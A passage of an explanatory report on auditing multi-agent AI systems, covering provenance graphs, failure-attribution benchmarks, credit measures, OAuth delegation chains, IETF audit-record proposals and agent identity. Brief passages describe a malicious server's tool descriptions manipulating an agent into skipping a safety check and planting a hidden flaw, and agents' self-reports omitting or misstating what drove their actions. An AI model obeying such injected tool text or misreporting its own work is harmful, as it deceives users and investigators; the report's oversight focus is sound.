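| Survival of edits | Left to each tool; a hash can help find moved lines | Notes follow most Git operations, with some gaps | Only if the editing program updates the manifest | A changed file needs a new attestation |
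| Adoption by late 2026 | Still a draft, with several companies behind it | Hundreds of teams, according to the company | Available on major media platforms | Established for builds; experimental for AI |

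## Can a workflow record show which agent caused a result?

An investigator who learns that the reviewing agent wrote line 35 still doesn't know what that agent had read, which tools it had called or whether an earlier agent had misled it. The formats for code, media and packages record the maker of each part of the finished product but mostly leave out the work that produced it. To capture that work, engineers record the whole workflow as a graph, like the PROV graph for Ana's patch, whose nodes include steps and pieces of data.

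Each step in a workflow leaves a small record, and a program later joins these records into a graph automatically. *LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) includes a record from a chemistry workflow that calculates the energy needed to break a chemical bond. The record gives the task's identifier, the computer it ran on, its start and end times and the processor load. A field called "used" lists the inputs, such as the two fragments into which the molecule splits, and a field called "generated" lists the results, including the bond energy. If a later task's record lists that energy as an input, the program can connect the two tasks in the graph.

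### Prompts and tool calls in the same graph

Many agent frameworks log prompts and responses, but usually separately from the records of the rest of the workflow. The logs then show what a model answered, but not which simulation produced the numbers in the prompt or how later steps used the answer. PROV-AGENT, a format Souza and colleagues designed for tracing mistakes between agents, combines the logs and workflow records in one graph by adding classes to the three basic types of W3C PROV.

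| PROV type | What PROV-AGENT adds |
|---|---|
| PROV agent | The AI agent |
| Activity | Each task in the workflow, each run of an agent's tool, each call to a model |
| Entity | Prompts, responses, the model and its settings, the workflow's own data, where a task ran and what computing resources it used |

Most of the arrows are standard PROV relations. A model call *used* a prompt and generated a response, which the graph attributes to the agent. PROV's *wasInformedBy*, which links two activities that exchange something, connects each tool run to the model calls it relied on.

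To capture all this, a programmer makes two small changes to the agent's code. One is a decorator, a line above a tool's function that causes the tool's inputs and outputs to be recorded whenever the function runs. The other is a wrapper around the language model that records the prompt, response, model name and settings such as temperature (how much randomness the model uses). A model call that bypasses the wrapper would be missing from the graph. The first version also stores only the agent's name and identifier, so it can't show whether somebody changed the agent's tools between two runs.

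Souza and colleagues tried the system on a workflow designed for a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. It repeats four steps for each layer of metal:

1. Sensors beside the printer measure the layer.
2. A physics model on a supercomputer predicts what different control settings would do to the next layers, and another program scores the predictions.
3. An agent sends the scores, its earlier decisions and some guidance from users to GPT-4o, a language model in the cloud, and chooses a setting.
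4. That choice becomes an input to the decision about the next layer.

The live connection between the sensors and the simulation wasn't ready, so the test ran on a workflow that mimics this one across the same three kinds of computer. The graph supported five queries:

| Query | Path through the graph |
|---|---|
| What led to this decision? | Back through the scores and the physics model to the sensor data and the experiment's setup |
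| What did the agent decide for layer 2, from what options, and why? | Back to the scores and the model's response |
| What prompt and response lay behind a surprising decision? | Back to that one model call |
| How did a decision influence later steps? | Forward through every later decision that used it |
| Where did an error start, and how far did it spread? | Back to the possible sources, then forward to the affected results |

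The preliminary test shows that the graph holds the right connections, but Souza and colleagues give no figures for how often the answers were correct or how much the recording slowed the work.

The last two queries also find only possible effects and causes. Each decision uses the one before it, so a forward search from layer 2 returns every later decision in the print, which may have thousands of layers. Many of those decisions might have been the same whatever the agent chose for layer 2. A backward search from a bad decision returns the sensor data, the physics model, the scores, the previous decision and the prompt. That list is much shorter than a list of everything that happened, but a person still has to work out which item was wrong.

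### Spans show who started what

OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard for monitoring software, describes the same work differently. Its unit is the span, which records one operation with a name, a start time, an end time and usually the identifier of the parent span that started it. All the spans from one job form a trace. A trace of the first part of Ana's patch might look like this:

```
Fix the bug                      Ana's agent
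├─ Read the bug report           Ana's agent
├─ Read the old code             Ana's agent
├─ Write lines 1–40              Ana's agent
└─ Delegate the rest             Ana's agent
   └─ Write lines 41–60          sub-agent
```

The tree of spans makes it easy to see delegation, delays and failed steps, which are mostly what engineers want from monitoring. Data flow is harder to see. The spans for reading the bug report and for writing lines 1 to 40 are siblings, and the tree doesn't record that the writing used the report. A PROV graph would record this with an arrow from the writing session to the report. Programmers can add links between spans, but they have to decide which ones to add.

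Wang and colleagues treat both PROV and OpenTelemetry as foundations that don't fully cover what agents produce, such as claims, items in memory and messages to other agents. They define an execution-provenance graph with two kinds of node. One is a piece of content, such as a document or a tool's output, and the other is an occurrence, such as a tool call or an act of delegation. Nine relations can connect the nodes, and they differ in what it takes to establish them:

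| Relations | Question | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Use, generate, update | What did a step read, produce or replace? | Mostly from the log |
| Derive | Did someone make this content by transforming that content? | Compare the two |
| Trigger, depend on | Would the step have happened, or gone the same way, without this? | Usually by changing or removing something and running the work again |
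| Support, contradict, invalidate | Does this content justify or undermine that claim? | Read both and judge |

PROV-AGENT and OpenTelemetry mostly supply the first row. An agent that opened ten files "used" all ten, even if nine made no difference to what it wrote. Time order doesn't show what made a difference either, and Wang and colleagues deliberately keep it out of the arrows because one step can follow another without depending on it. They write that a log can show that a sub-agent sent a message, but "never that the outcome would have differed without it".

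The agent's own explanation does not reliably fill the gap, because it is also model output. The model may cite a passage it didn't use, or act on a remembered item it never mentions. For example, PROV-AGENT's second query returns the reason GPT-4o gave for its layer 2 choice, which may not be what determined that choice. Wang and colleagues therefore want each arrow to be labeled to show whether software recorded it, someone inferred it later, or the agent declared it.

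### One scientist and a team of agents

Complete logs, with a lot of interpretation, can show how people and agents divided a piece of work. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions at Brookhaven National Laboratory, totalling more than 50 active hours, in which one scientist directed a team of agents. Together they mapped films of tiny self-assembled crystals with X-rays, choosing each new measurement based on earlier ones. A lead agent turned the scientist's goals into tasks for specialist agents, which ran the instrument, analysed the data, chose where to measure next and drew live plots. The system kept every message between them.

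Afterwards an auditing agent reconstructed who had contributed what:

1. Language models labelled the purpose of each message without seeing who sent it.
2. They listed the ideas, decisions, findings and corrections in the relevant messages.
3. They linked these to one another, for example a decision to the idea it took up. A link counted only if two of three further checks agreed that it was real.
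4. They joined the links into chains that ran from an idea through a decision and a code edit to a result.

The scientist's share of the work depends enormously on what one counts:

| Measure | Scientist's share across the three sessions |
|---|---|
| Amount of text | Under 1% |
| Ideas proposed | 20–21% |
| Decisions on ideas that came up in an earlier message | 31–38% |
| Decisions on somebody else's idea | 51–55% |
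| Messages whose main purpose was to put forward an idea | 58–72% |

The second and last rows differ so much because the lead agent wrote few messages that were mainly ideas but included many ideas in messages about other things. None of the five figures is right for every purpose. A byline committee might care most about ideas, and a safety inspector about who approved them.

Corrections were even harder to attribute to one participant. Between 59% and 68% involved at least two participants, and in only 7–13% did the same participant make, notice and fix the error. In one case, the lead agent had confirmed that the smallest step between measurements was 0.01 mm, but the scientist saw on a plot that the points still lay on a 0.05 mm grid. The agent that chose the points then corrected its program, so a record of code edits alone would omit the scientist's contribution.

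The individual links are less reliable than the overall shares. Two human annotators agreed only moderately about the purpose of each message in a sample of 60 that deliberately included hard cases (0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The auditing agent agreed with each of them about as well. In checks of whole chains, two OpenAI models confirmed 79–94% and a human annotator confirmed 62–86%. The main findings held when Luthra and colleagues counted only the chains that both models confirmed, but they come from one scientist at one instrument, and nobody repeated a session with a participant missing. According to the log, the scientist noticed the grid first, but an agent might have noticed it an hour later.

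### Naming the agent at fault

Blame for a failure depends on what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines this precisely. An agent's mistake at one step of a failed run is a decisive error if correcting it, with the earlier steps unchanged and the later steps allowed to adjust, would make the run succeed. The responsible agent is the one that made the earliest decisive error.

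The rule that assigns fault to the earliest error is a convention. Suppose one agent misreads a date at step 3, and a second agent, assigned to check dates, approves it at step 8. Correcting either step would save the run. Under the rule, the first agent is at fault, though a manager might reasonably hold the checker more responsible.

The benchmark built on this definition, Who&When, has 184 logs of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. The tasks were realistic questions that often required searching the web. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total finding the responsible agent and the decisive step in each log. Each was unsure about 15–30% of their answers, and they settled those by discussion. They worked from the logs and the websites the agents had visited and did not rerun the systems, so the labels are judgements about what would have happened.

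Zhang and colleagues then asked language models to do the same job. They gave a model the whole log at once, showed it one step at a time, or had it repeatedly choose the half that contained the mistake. The best results were 53.5% correct for the agent and 14.2% for the exact step. The result for the exact step is hardly better than guessing. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a randomly chosen step was right about 13% of the time on nearly the same set of logs.

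Methods improved a lot in 2026. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* that accuracy tends to fall as logs get longer, so they shortened the logs they gave the model. Their filter, DuoTrace, learns what steps in successful runs look like, then passes on only the most unusual fifth of the steps in a failed run, along with the steps directly before and after them in the chain of calls. With the filter, GPT-5 identified 29.9% of the decisive steps, up from 16.3%, and the best combination reached 50.0%.

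*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) did slightly better by having a model build a graph first. The model works out which steps used which earlier results, traces suspicious steps backwards and forwards, and judges which correction would have made the run succeed. In one log, a web-browsing agent fetched a ranking of films at step 12, an assistant compared it with another ranking at step 16, and step 19 gave the answer as five shared films, when the correct answer was six. The graph runs from 12 to 16 to 19, and it would look the same whichever step was wrong. DeFA could identify step 16 as the error only because it compared the contents of the steps. The fetched table included the film *Demon Slayer*, which the assistant had overlooked.

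| Method | Test | Agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 2025 | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| DuoTrace, best combination | Who&When | 72.3% | 50.0% |
| DeFA | Who&When | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| DeFA | Who&When Pro, 300 text runs | 85.4% | 80.3% |
| ReCast | Who&When, automatically built teams | not reported | 45.4% |
| ReCast | Who&When, hand-built team | not reported | 33.3% |
| ReCast | Who&When Pro, after training on it | not reported | 91.4% |

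The high scores on Who&When Pro are less impressive than they look, because its errors were inserted deliberately. This means their locations are known, but they probably also stand out more from an otherwise sound run. When Deng and colleagues simply gave a model the whole log, it found about 70% of the faulty steps in Pro and only 15–18% in the original benchmark. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves Pro's single-agent runs out of its tests because attribution on them is nearly solved. On TraceElephant, another benchmark of failed multi-agent runs, ReCast found only 27–36% of the faulty steps.

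For failures that arose naturally, the best methods find the exact step responsible about half the time and identify the wrong agent in more than a quarter of cases. They are useful for debugging, where a wrong guess wastes a few minutes of an engineer's time, but their results would be a poor basis for billing one of the companies behind the agents for the damage.

Some of the remaining error may come from the labels, since there isn't always one right answer. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) introduces a benchmark that accepts more than one expert view of the same failure. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the step where a run first went wrong from the step where a correction would have prevented the failure. The two steps can differ, for instance when an early mistake does no harm until a later agent relies on it.

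### Finding the turning point by rerunning

A more direct approach is to rerun the work from different points. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) does this for 47 failed attempts by agents to repair software, restarting many times from each point to estimate the agent's chance of success. The decisive step is the one where that chance drops.

In one 51-step run on the plotting library Matplotlib, the decisive step was step 12. The agent didn't edit the code until step 31, and the first explicit sign of failure came at step 35. Someone reading the log backwards from there would have had to go back 23 steps, past the edit that looked like the mistake. Across the 47 runs, the decisive step typically came 28% of the way through.

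Identifying step 12 in the Matplotlib run took 248 continuations, and the result still describes only a change in probability. The agent had an estimated 31% chance of success when it started. The result shows that step 12 eliminated a chance that was always low, which is a weaker claim than that step 12 caused the failure.

### Credit by removal

The same idea can measure credit for a success. Call the full team of agents N, and let v(N) be how well it does, such as the share of tasks it completes. Leave-one-out credit is the amount the team loses when agent i is missing:

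```
leave-one-out credit of i = v(N) − v(N without i)
```

This gives the wrong answer when agents can stand in for each other. Suppose agents A and B each diagnose the bug in Ana's library, and either diagnosis is enough to fix it. The value is 1 if at least one of them takes part and 0 if neither does. Removing A leaves the value at 1 because B is still there, so A's credit is 1 − 1 = 0. B's credit is 0 for the same reason, so neither agent gets credit for a fix that needed at least one of them.

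The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, avoids this by also considering smaller teams. With n agents in total, it adds up the following over every team S that lacks agent i, including the empty team:

```
Shapley credit of i = sum over S of

   |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)!
   ─────────────────────  ×  [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]
            n!
```

Here |S| is the number of agents in S. The bracket is what i adds to that team. The fraction is the chance that exactly the members of S are already present when i arrives, if the agents join one at a time in random order. For A there are two cases:

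| Already present | Chance | What A adds |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1/2 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| B | 1/2 | 1 − 1 = 0 |

A's credit is therefore ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½, and B's is the same. The two credits add up to the full value of the fix, as Shapley credits always do when a team with no members has a value of zero.

Shapley credit doesn't show whether an agent was necessary. Suppose instead that the fix needs both diagnoses. Each agent now adds 1 if it arrives second and 0 if it arrives first, so each again gets ½, while leave-one-out gives each 1. A manager deciding whether the team can do without A needs to tell these two cases apart, and only the leave-one-out scores differ between them. Shapley is the better choice for sharing out a fixed reward.

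Leave-one-out also requires less testing than the exact Shapley value. For a team of five, it requires testing six versions of the team, compared with up to 32 for Shapley. *Agents that Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods on four sets of tasks: crafting in a Minecraft-like game, office work, research in a fixed collection of documents, and competitive programming. The methods that test many combinations used 2.2 to 11.9 times as many tokens as leave-one-out. Leave-one-out still ranked agents in a fairly similar order to Shapley, with average correlations between 0.66 and 0.82, where 1 means an identical order.

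The office tasks were the exception. Two of the five agents had the same role, handling customer records and email, and adding the second brought no further gain. The correlation between the two rankings fell to between 0.10 and 0.50, which shows the problem of A and B in a real system. Leave-one-out is a sensible shortcut when each agent has its own job, but it is misleading when the designer has included a redundant agent.

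Lu and colleagues also tested a shortcut that takes much less computation: asking a language model how the team would have done without a given agent. On the crafting game, its predictions were wrong in 30–52% of cases, usually because it predicted success when the smaller team failed. A stronger model did no better. Automated blame may be unreliable for the same reason, since a model that reads a log to find the decisive error has to predict how the run would have gone without that error.

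Even actually removing an agent doesn't measure its importance in general. Removing the agent that coordinates the others may stop the whole system, which makes that agent look vital even if almost any model could do its job. Lu and colleagues got different results when they kept an agent's role but swapped its model for another. In a medical advice system, replacing the models behind three agents raised the system's ethics score by 4 percentage points without hurting diagnostic accuracy, while removing three agents lowered the ethics score by 4.6 points. To say how much an agent mattered, someone must first specify what would have been there instead and which result they care about.

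These credits are also averages over many tasks. They might show that the reviewing agent usually improves patches, even if it ruined this one.

### What would settle the case of line 35

Suppose the investigator has the full graph of Ana's patch and a security flaw in line 35. Some of the questions need nothing more, and others need a different sort of evidence:

| Question | What could answer it |
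|---|---|
| Which agent wrote the line, and what had it read? | The graph |
| Did the rewrite introduce the flaw? | Putting back the old lines 31–40 and testing the code |
| Would the reviewing agent have made the mistake without seeing the old lines? | Many reruns, with and without them |
| Did Ana's deadline make her agent careless? | Many reruns, with and without that sentence in her prompt |
| Should Ben have caught it? | A judgement about what Ben had agreed to check |

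The second question takes much less work to answer than the ones below it, because only the code has to be rerun, not the agents. The same code normally gives the same result, so one test may be enough. The test is possible only if somebody kept the old lines of code, which is a good reason for a record to include discarded versions.

Rerunning the agents is harder. The investigator needs the original prompts and tool results, as well as the same version of each model, which the vendor may have withdrawn. Ana may also have good reasons for not wanting her prompt kept. If careless code turns up in 30% of reruns with the deadline and 20% without it, the deadline probably made carelessness more likely, but it may have made no difference in the original run.

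Reruns cannot show whether Ana or Ben is at fault. Ben could have prevented the flaw by rejecting the patch, and Ana could have prevented it by never asking for the patch. Both are causes in the sense that reruns measure, but fault depends on what each of them had a duty to do.

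## How can an agent's action be traced back to the person it acted for?

The record has to show that Ana's agent, Fixer, took the action and was acting for her before anyone can ask what she had a duty to do. Many systems record only one name. If Ana lets Fixer use her login at the site that hosts the library's code, the site's log will show that Ana submitted a patch, whether she or Fixer did. If the sub-agent uses the same login, its actions will also appear under Ana's name.

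*Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes giving agents personal and work credentials, such as passwords and keys, as a frequent shortcut. When an agent uses a person's credentials, or runs on a laptop under the person's own account, its actions are recorded as that person's. The user then can't prove that a mistake was the agent's, and nobody can disprove it if the user blames the agent for something they did themselves.

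Giving an agent an API key, a fixed code that a program sends to a service with each request, doesn't help much in tracing the agent's actions to a person. Anyone who gets hold of the key can use it, so the log shows which key was used but not who used it. NIST wants agents to have their own identifiers and credentials, bound to the identity of whoever operates them.

### Two names in one token

Most of the machinery for this exists in OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard that lets people give software limited access to an account without handing over a password. The user's approval goes to an authorization server, which issues an access token, a piece of data that the software presents with each request. An extension called RFC 8693, which Jones, Nadalin and colleagues published in 2020 as *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, lets software trade one token for another. It distinguishes two ways of acting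 for someone:

- *Impersonation:* the agent receives some of Ana's rights, and the service can't tell it apart from Ana.
- *Delegation:* the agent receives some of Ana's rights but keeps its own identity, and the service can see that it is acting for her.

For delegation, the exchange works like this:

1. Fixer sends the authorization server a *subject token*, which represents Ana.
2. It also sends an *actor token*, which represents Fixer.
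3. The server checks both tokens and decides, under its own policy, whether Fixer may act for Ana.
4. The server issues a new token for the code host. Its "sub" field (subject) names Ana, and its "act" field (actor) names Fixer.
5. Fixer presents the new token, and the code host can log both names.

The actor token is optional. If Fixer leaves it out, the exchange can only produce impersonation, and the new token names only Ana. A system can therefore follow the standard fully and still have the original problem. Even when Fixer supplies both tokens, the server might not issue one that names both Ana and Fixer.

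When Fixer passes work to its sub-agent, another exchange can put one "act" field inside another:

```
{
  "sub": "ana",
  "act": {
    "sub": "fixer-subagent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "fixer"
    }
  }
}
```

The outermost actor is making the current request, and the most deeply nested actor came first. The delegation chain therefore runs from Ana to Fixer to the sub-agent.

Jones and colleagues allow a service to consider only the token's top-level fields and the current actor when it decides whether to allow a request. Earlier actors, named deeper in the token, are "informational only". If the code host distrusts Fixer but not the sub-agent, it can't use the presence of Fixer's name as a reason to refuse the request, but it can still log the name for investigators.

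A token exchange happens once and doesn't tightly link the old and new tokens, so the standard also doesn't guarantee that cancelling the first cancels the second. If Ana withdraws Fixer's access, the sub-agent's token may keep working until it expires. The chain would correctly show that Ana once gave permission, but not that she had since withdrawn it.

Several engineers want to fill gaps in the standard. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, point out that the standard has no common rules for preserving and checking a chain through successive exchanges. One company's server might keep every earlier actor while another keeps only the latest. They propose six ways to handle the chain, which differ partly in how much of it they disclose. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, adds that existing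 standards have no consistent way to classify actors. The "act" field could name an AI system or Ana's human assistant, and the code host might not be able to tell which.

A chain can also include systems that don't use OAuth. Kieran Sweeney, an engineer commenting on a proposal for auditing agents, asked for guidance on steps that use cookies or API keys. If the sub-agent uses a shared API key to access the code host, the code host never receives the token that names Ana.

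### Records that connect a request to its result

A token shows who may do something, but not what the person asked for or what happened next. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, propose a set of records to connect these. Each participant records its own part, and an auditor later puts the parts together. The September draft has four types of record:

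| Type | What it records |
|---|---|
| Interaction | Prompts, responses, approvals and refusals, including conversations between agents |
| Action | A call to a tool or service |
| Delegation | Who gave authority to whom, what it covers and any conditions on it |
| Authorization transition | A change in what someone may do, such as a new approval, a restriction or an expiry |

A trace identifier is a shared code that links records made by different parties about one task. Each record can also have a parent identifier, which points to an earlier event that led to the recorded one. Agents and services send both identifiers with their requests, for example in an access token or web request headers, so no central system has to monitor every action.

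Suppose Fixer works on Ana's patch in a fork of the library and has to ask her before it submits anything to the real project. Every record below has the trace identifier "patch-7".

| Record | Type | Parent | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| int-1 | Interaction | None | Ana asks Fixer to fix the bug |
| auth-1 | Authorization transition | int-1 | Ana allows Fixer to write to the fork |
| del-1 | Delegation | int-1 | Fixer allows its sub-agent to write to the fork for 30 minutes |
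| act-1 | Action | del-1 | The sub-agent saves lines 41–60 |
| int-2 | Interaction | int-1 | Fixer asks to submit the patch, and Ana agrees |
| auth-2 | Authorization transition | int-2 | Fixer may now submit to the project |
| act-2 | Action | int-2 | Fixer submits the patch |

In the draft's provisional format, the delegation and the sub-agent's action might look like this:

```
{
  "event_id": "del-1",
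  "trace_id": "patch-7",
  "parent_id": "int-1",
  "timestamp": "2026-11-20T09:20:00Z",
  "type": "delegation",
  "delegator": {"type": "agent", "id": "fixer-81"},
  "delegatee": {"type": "agent", "id": "fixer-81-sub-1"},
  "scope": ["fork.write"],
  "constraints": {"expires_at": "2026-11-20T09:50:00Z"}
}

{
  "event_id": "act-1",
  "trace_id": "patch-7",
  "parent_id": "del-1",
  "timestamp": "2026-11-20T09:31:00Z",
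  "type": "action",
  "actor": {"type": "agent", "id": "fixer-81-sub-1"},
  "on_behalf_of": {"type": "user", "id": "ana"},
  "action": {
    "type": "api_call",
    "target": "codehost.example",
    "operation": "save_file"
  },
  "delegation_chain": ["ana", "fixer-81", "fixer-81-sub-1"],
  "authorization": {
    "scope": ["fork.write"],
    "expires_at": "2026-11-20T09:50:00Z"
  }
}
```

An investigator who starts from lines 41–60 finds act-1, then follows the parent links to del-1 and int-1, the record of Ana's request. The times show that the sub-agent acted 11 minutes into its 30-minute permission. The record auth-1 shows that Fixer had the permission it passed on.

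That last check matters because an agent shouldn't be able to give away more authority than it has. The order of events matters too. Three of the draft's sample records share a trace identifier. In one, an agent adds an event to a calendar at 10:00. In another, the user, who had previously allowed only reading, gives permission to write to the calendar at 10:02. This is probably an oversight, since Kühlewind and Birkholz are only illustrating the formats, but an auditor who found those records in a real log should ask how the agent wrote to the calendar before it had permission.

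The draft is less clear about who writes the action record. One passage assigns this to the agent, and another to the point where the action takes effect, which here would be the code host. The code host is the better choice because an agent reporting on itself can leave things out. Kühlewind and Birkholz want services to record requests as they receive them, not as the agent describes them.

The reviewing agent that rewrote lines 31 to 40 acted for the project and had no authority from Ana, so it doesn't belong in her delegation chain. Its own chain should start with the project, even if its records share the identifier "patch-7" so that an investigator can find them. Otherwise a reader could easily assume that everything with that identifier was done on Ana's behalf.

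### Who booked the wrong flight?

Kühlewind and Birkholz give an example where the fault could lie with any of three companies' agents. A traveller asks an agent to book a cheap flight. That agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent. The traveller ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled, and wants a refund from whoever is to blame.

The way to find out is to compare what each agent received with what it passed on. Suppose the traveller asked for the cheapest economy seat. The records could show any of these:

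| Traveller's agent asked the agency for | Agency's agent asked the airline for | First to depart from the request |
|---|---|---|
| Any seat | Any seat | Traveller's agent |
| Cheapest economy seat | Any seat | Agency's agent |
| Cheapest economy seat | Cheapest economy seat | Airline's agent |

The delegation records alone wouldn't settle this. All three agents might have had permission to book flights, which covers business class as well as economy. The difference is in the interaction records, which contain the messages between the agents. More detailed permissions, such as one limited to economy fares under a certain price, would help because the airline's system could then have refused the booking.

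Finding the first departure from the traveller's instructions doesn't always show who was at fault. If the airline had no economy seats left, for example, its agent's mistake would be selling a business-class ticket without asking anyone. The draft allows for this by including a missing request for approval among the things an auditor should be able to identify. The traveller's agent might share the blame if it saw the fare and paid anyway.

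Each company also keeps its own record. If the agency's agent records that it received a request for any seat, while the traveller's agent records that it asked for economy, at least one record is wrong. Two records are still better than one, because an auditor can compare them and see which message is in dispute. Attestations and transparency logs can make records harder to rewrite afterwards. But Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that the architecture doesn't solve cases where a service refuses to record what happened or where operators in every role collude.

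### A proposal still looking for a working group

Token exchange is a finished standard, while the audit architecture is a proposal from two engineers to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Their September draft expires in March 2027 unless they update it. Its field names are placeholders, and it lists the exact record formats among the specifications still to be written.

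In May 2026 Mirja Kühlewind asked the IETF for a "birds of a feather" (BoF) session on the subject, a meeting to discuss whether a topic deserves a working group. According to her request, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, existing logs and authorization systems each capture part of an agent's behaviour but don't connect it across organisations. The request also lists six IETF groups whose technology overlaps with the idea.

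Thomas Fossati, quoted in *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter*, had already seen "quite a lot of overlap" with work on OAuth and other standards. The IETF declined Kühlewind's request on 6 July, and the request's public history includes no reason. The September draft presents the architecture mainly as a way to combine existing standards, with new records to connect them.

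The IETF scheduled the session for its November meeting in San Francisco, still under the name AUDIT. The 90-minute agenda excluded presentations of specific solutions and reserved the longest slot for open discussion of what a working group should cover. As of early December, it was unclear whether the IETF would form a working group.

For now, a code host can adopt token exchange and log both Ana and her agent, but it can't rely on another company's agent to produce matching records.

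### Identifying software, a running copy or a person

The name "fixer-81" in Ana's records could refer to the product, which thousands of people use, or to the one copy that ran on Ana's task that morning. Flanagan (2026) reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that a joint session at the November IETF meeting discussed this ambiguity. OAuth's identifiers for software have not always distinguished a program from a particular running copy of it.

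Each choice helps with a different question:

| What the identifier names | Example | What it helps an investigator find | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Fixer, version 3 | Other work by the same faulty version | Which copy acted, and for whom |
| Running instance | The sub-agent that started at 9:20 | What one copy did during one task | Who gave it authority |
| Principal | Ana | Whose authority the agent used | Which agent acted |

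An agent's behaviour depends on its instructions as well as its code, so an entry in the software row such as "Fixer, version 3" is a good guide to what the agent will do only if its instructions are also the same. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, told NIST that two agents on the same model can behave in fundamentally different ways if they have different contexts, and that current systems have no standard way to represent this. An attacker could exploit that gap by reusing a trusted agent's identity in a setting where nobody should trust it.

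The second participant in that joint session, the IETF group on Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE), works on identity for workloads, which are running programs such as web services. Kühlewind and Birkholz treat an agent as a type of workload, with an identifier that is valid within one organisation's domain and a credential that is normally short-lived. The agent generates and keeps a secret key, which it uses to prove that the credential is its own. A thief who copies only the credential can't use it, whereas a stolen API key works on its own.

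A sub-agent that exists for only a few minutes can use a credential that expires when the sub-agent finishes, as long as the records keep the identifier and whatever a later investigator needs to check it. This addresses Casper and Mindermann's worry that giving each sub-agent lasting credentials is impractical.

NIST is still working out what to recommend. In February its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, asked for comments on whether an agent's identity should be fixed or change with each task, and whether it should be tied to particular hardware, software or organisations (*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*). The August post, which drew on the replies, favours unique identifiers for agents and short-lived credentials for short-lived agents. Harold Booth and three colleagues continued the series in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity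 Management Systems*.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposes using three tokens to link the user's and agent's identities while keeping them separate. One token identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and in the third the user authorises the agent to act within stated limits. The proposal extends OAuth and a related login standard, OpenID Connect. For Ana's patch, Fixer could keep the same identity from task to task while each new task gets its own limits.

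A complete record should probably include all three rows of the table, but not everyone needs to see all three. Flanagan notes that a service can verify an agent's authority without identifying who gave it. The code host may need to confirm that somebody with the right to submit patches authorised this one, and an investigator may later need to know that it was Ana.

A name also doesn't determine what an agent should be allowed to do. *Intent, Not Identity* (Reyzelman, 2026) argues that the identity systems now being built will let a website learn who is asking for access, but not whether to grant it.

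### What a valid chain doesn't show about Ana

If every token and record is genuine, and each party had the authority it used, the chain shows that authority passed from Ana to Fixer and from Fixer to the sub-agent. It doesn't show that Ana wanted the result or understood what she was approving.

The record auth-2 shows that Ana approved the submission at a certain time. Like her sign-off, it doesn't show whether she read the patch. She may have clicked "allow" out of habit on her fifteenth request of the morning. NIST calls this problem consent fatigue and compares it to a known login attack in which a thief sends someone approval requests until they accept one by reflex. Asking Ana to approve more steps makes each approval weaker evidence that she was paying attention.

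As an alternative, NIST mentions having the user approve a plan for the whole task, sometimes called a flight plan. Ana would then get fewer interruptions and might read the one request she gets. But she would approve the plan before seeing the patch, so her approval is better evidence of what she wanted than of whether she accepted the final code.

A permission also allows much more than the person wants. Fixer's permission to write to the fork covers a careless repair as well as a careful one. Flanagan imagines an agent that buys something its user told it not to buy. The agent might have had valid permission to spend the money, so only the instructions would show that it did something wrong. This is a strong reason to connect the permission to Ana's original prompt, though prompts are often vague. If the traveller asked only for a "cheap flight", an agent could defend buying a heavily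 discounted business-class ticket.

Someone outside the delegation chain may also be the real source of an action. The OpenID Foundation warns that a malicious server can describe its tools in a way that manipulates an agent, for example into skipping a safety check. If such a description led Fixer to add a hidden flaw to the patch, the records would still correctly show the chain from Ana to Fixer to the code host, but the attacker wouldn't appear in it because nobody delegated anything to them. An investigator would need a record of what Fixer had read, which PROV-AGENT's graph can hold.

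Designers can make an approval more informative by recording what the person saw. If Fixer's request had read "Submit this 60-line patch? You have not opened lines 41 to 60", and the record kept those words, Ana could hardly say later that she thought she had checked everything, though she could still say that she didn't understand the code.

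## What makes an agent's audit log reliable evidence?

The words of Ana's approval prompt are useful in a dispute only if nobody could have changed them afterwards. Most agents' logs give little assurance of that because they are usually plain text. As Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2026) point out in *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, people can alter such files with the text editor that came with their computer.

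### What agents log by default

Coding agents generally keep a log of each session. Birkholz and Heldt (2026), in *Verifiable Agent Conversations*, an earlier version of the same proposal, compared 1,452 sessions from Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, OpenCode and Cursor. In February 2026 the five agents' logs contained the following:

| Content of the log | Agents that record it |
|---|---|
| The tool called and its inputs | 5 of 5 |
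| The tool's output | 4 of 5 |
| Times | 4 of 5 |
| The model's name | 4 of 5 |
| An identifier for the session | 4 of 5 |
| An identifier for each entry | 3 of 5 |
| Whether the tool call succeeded | 3 of 5 |

Cursor was the agent whose logs had no times, model names or session identifiers. A log like that can show that an agent edited one file and then another, but not whether the second edit came before or after the user approved it.

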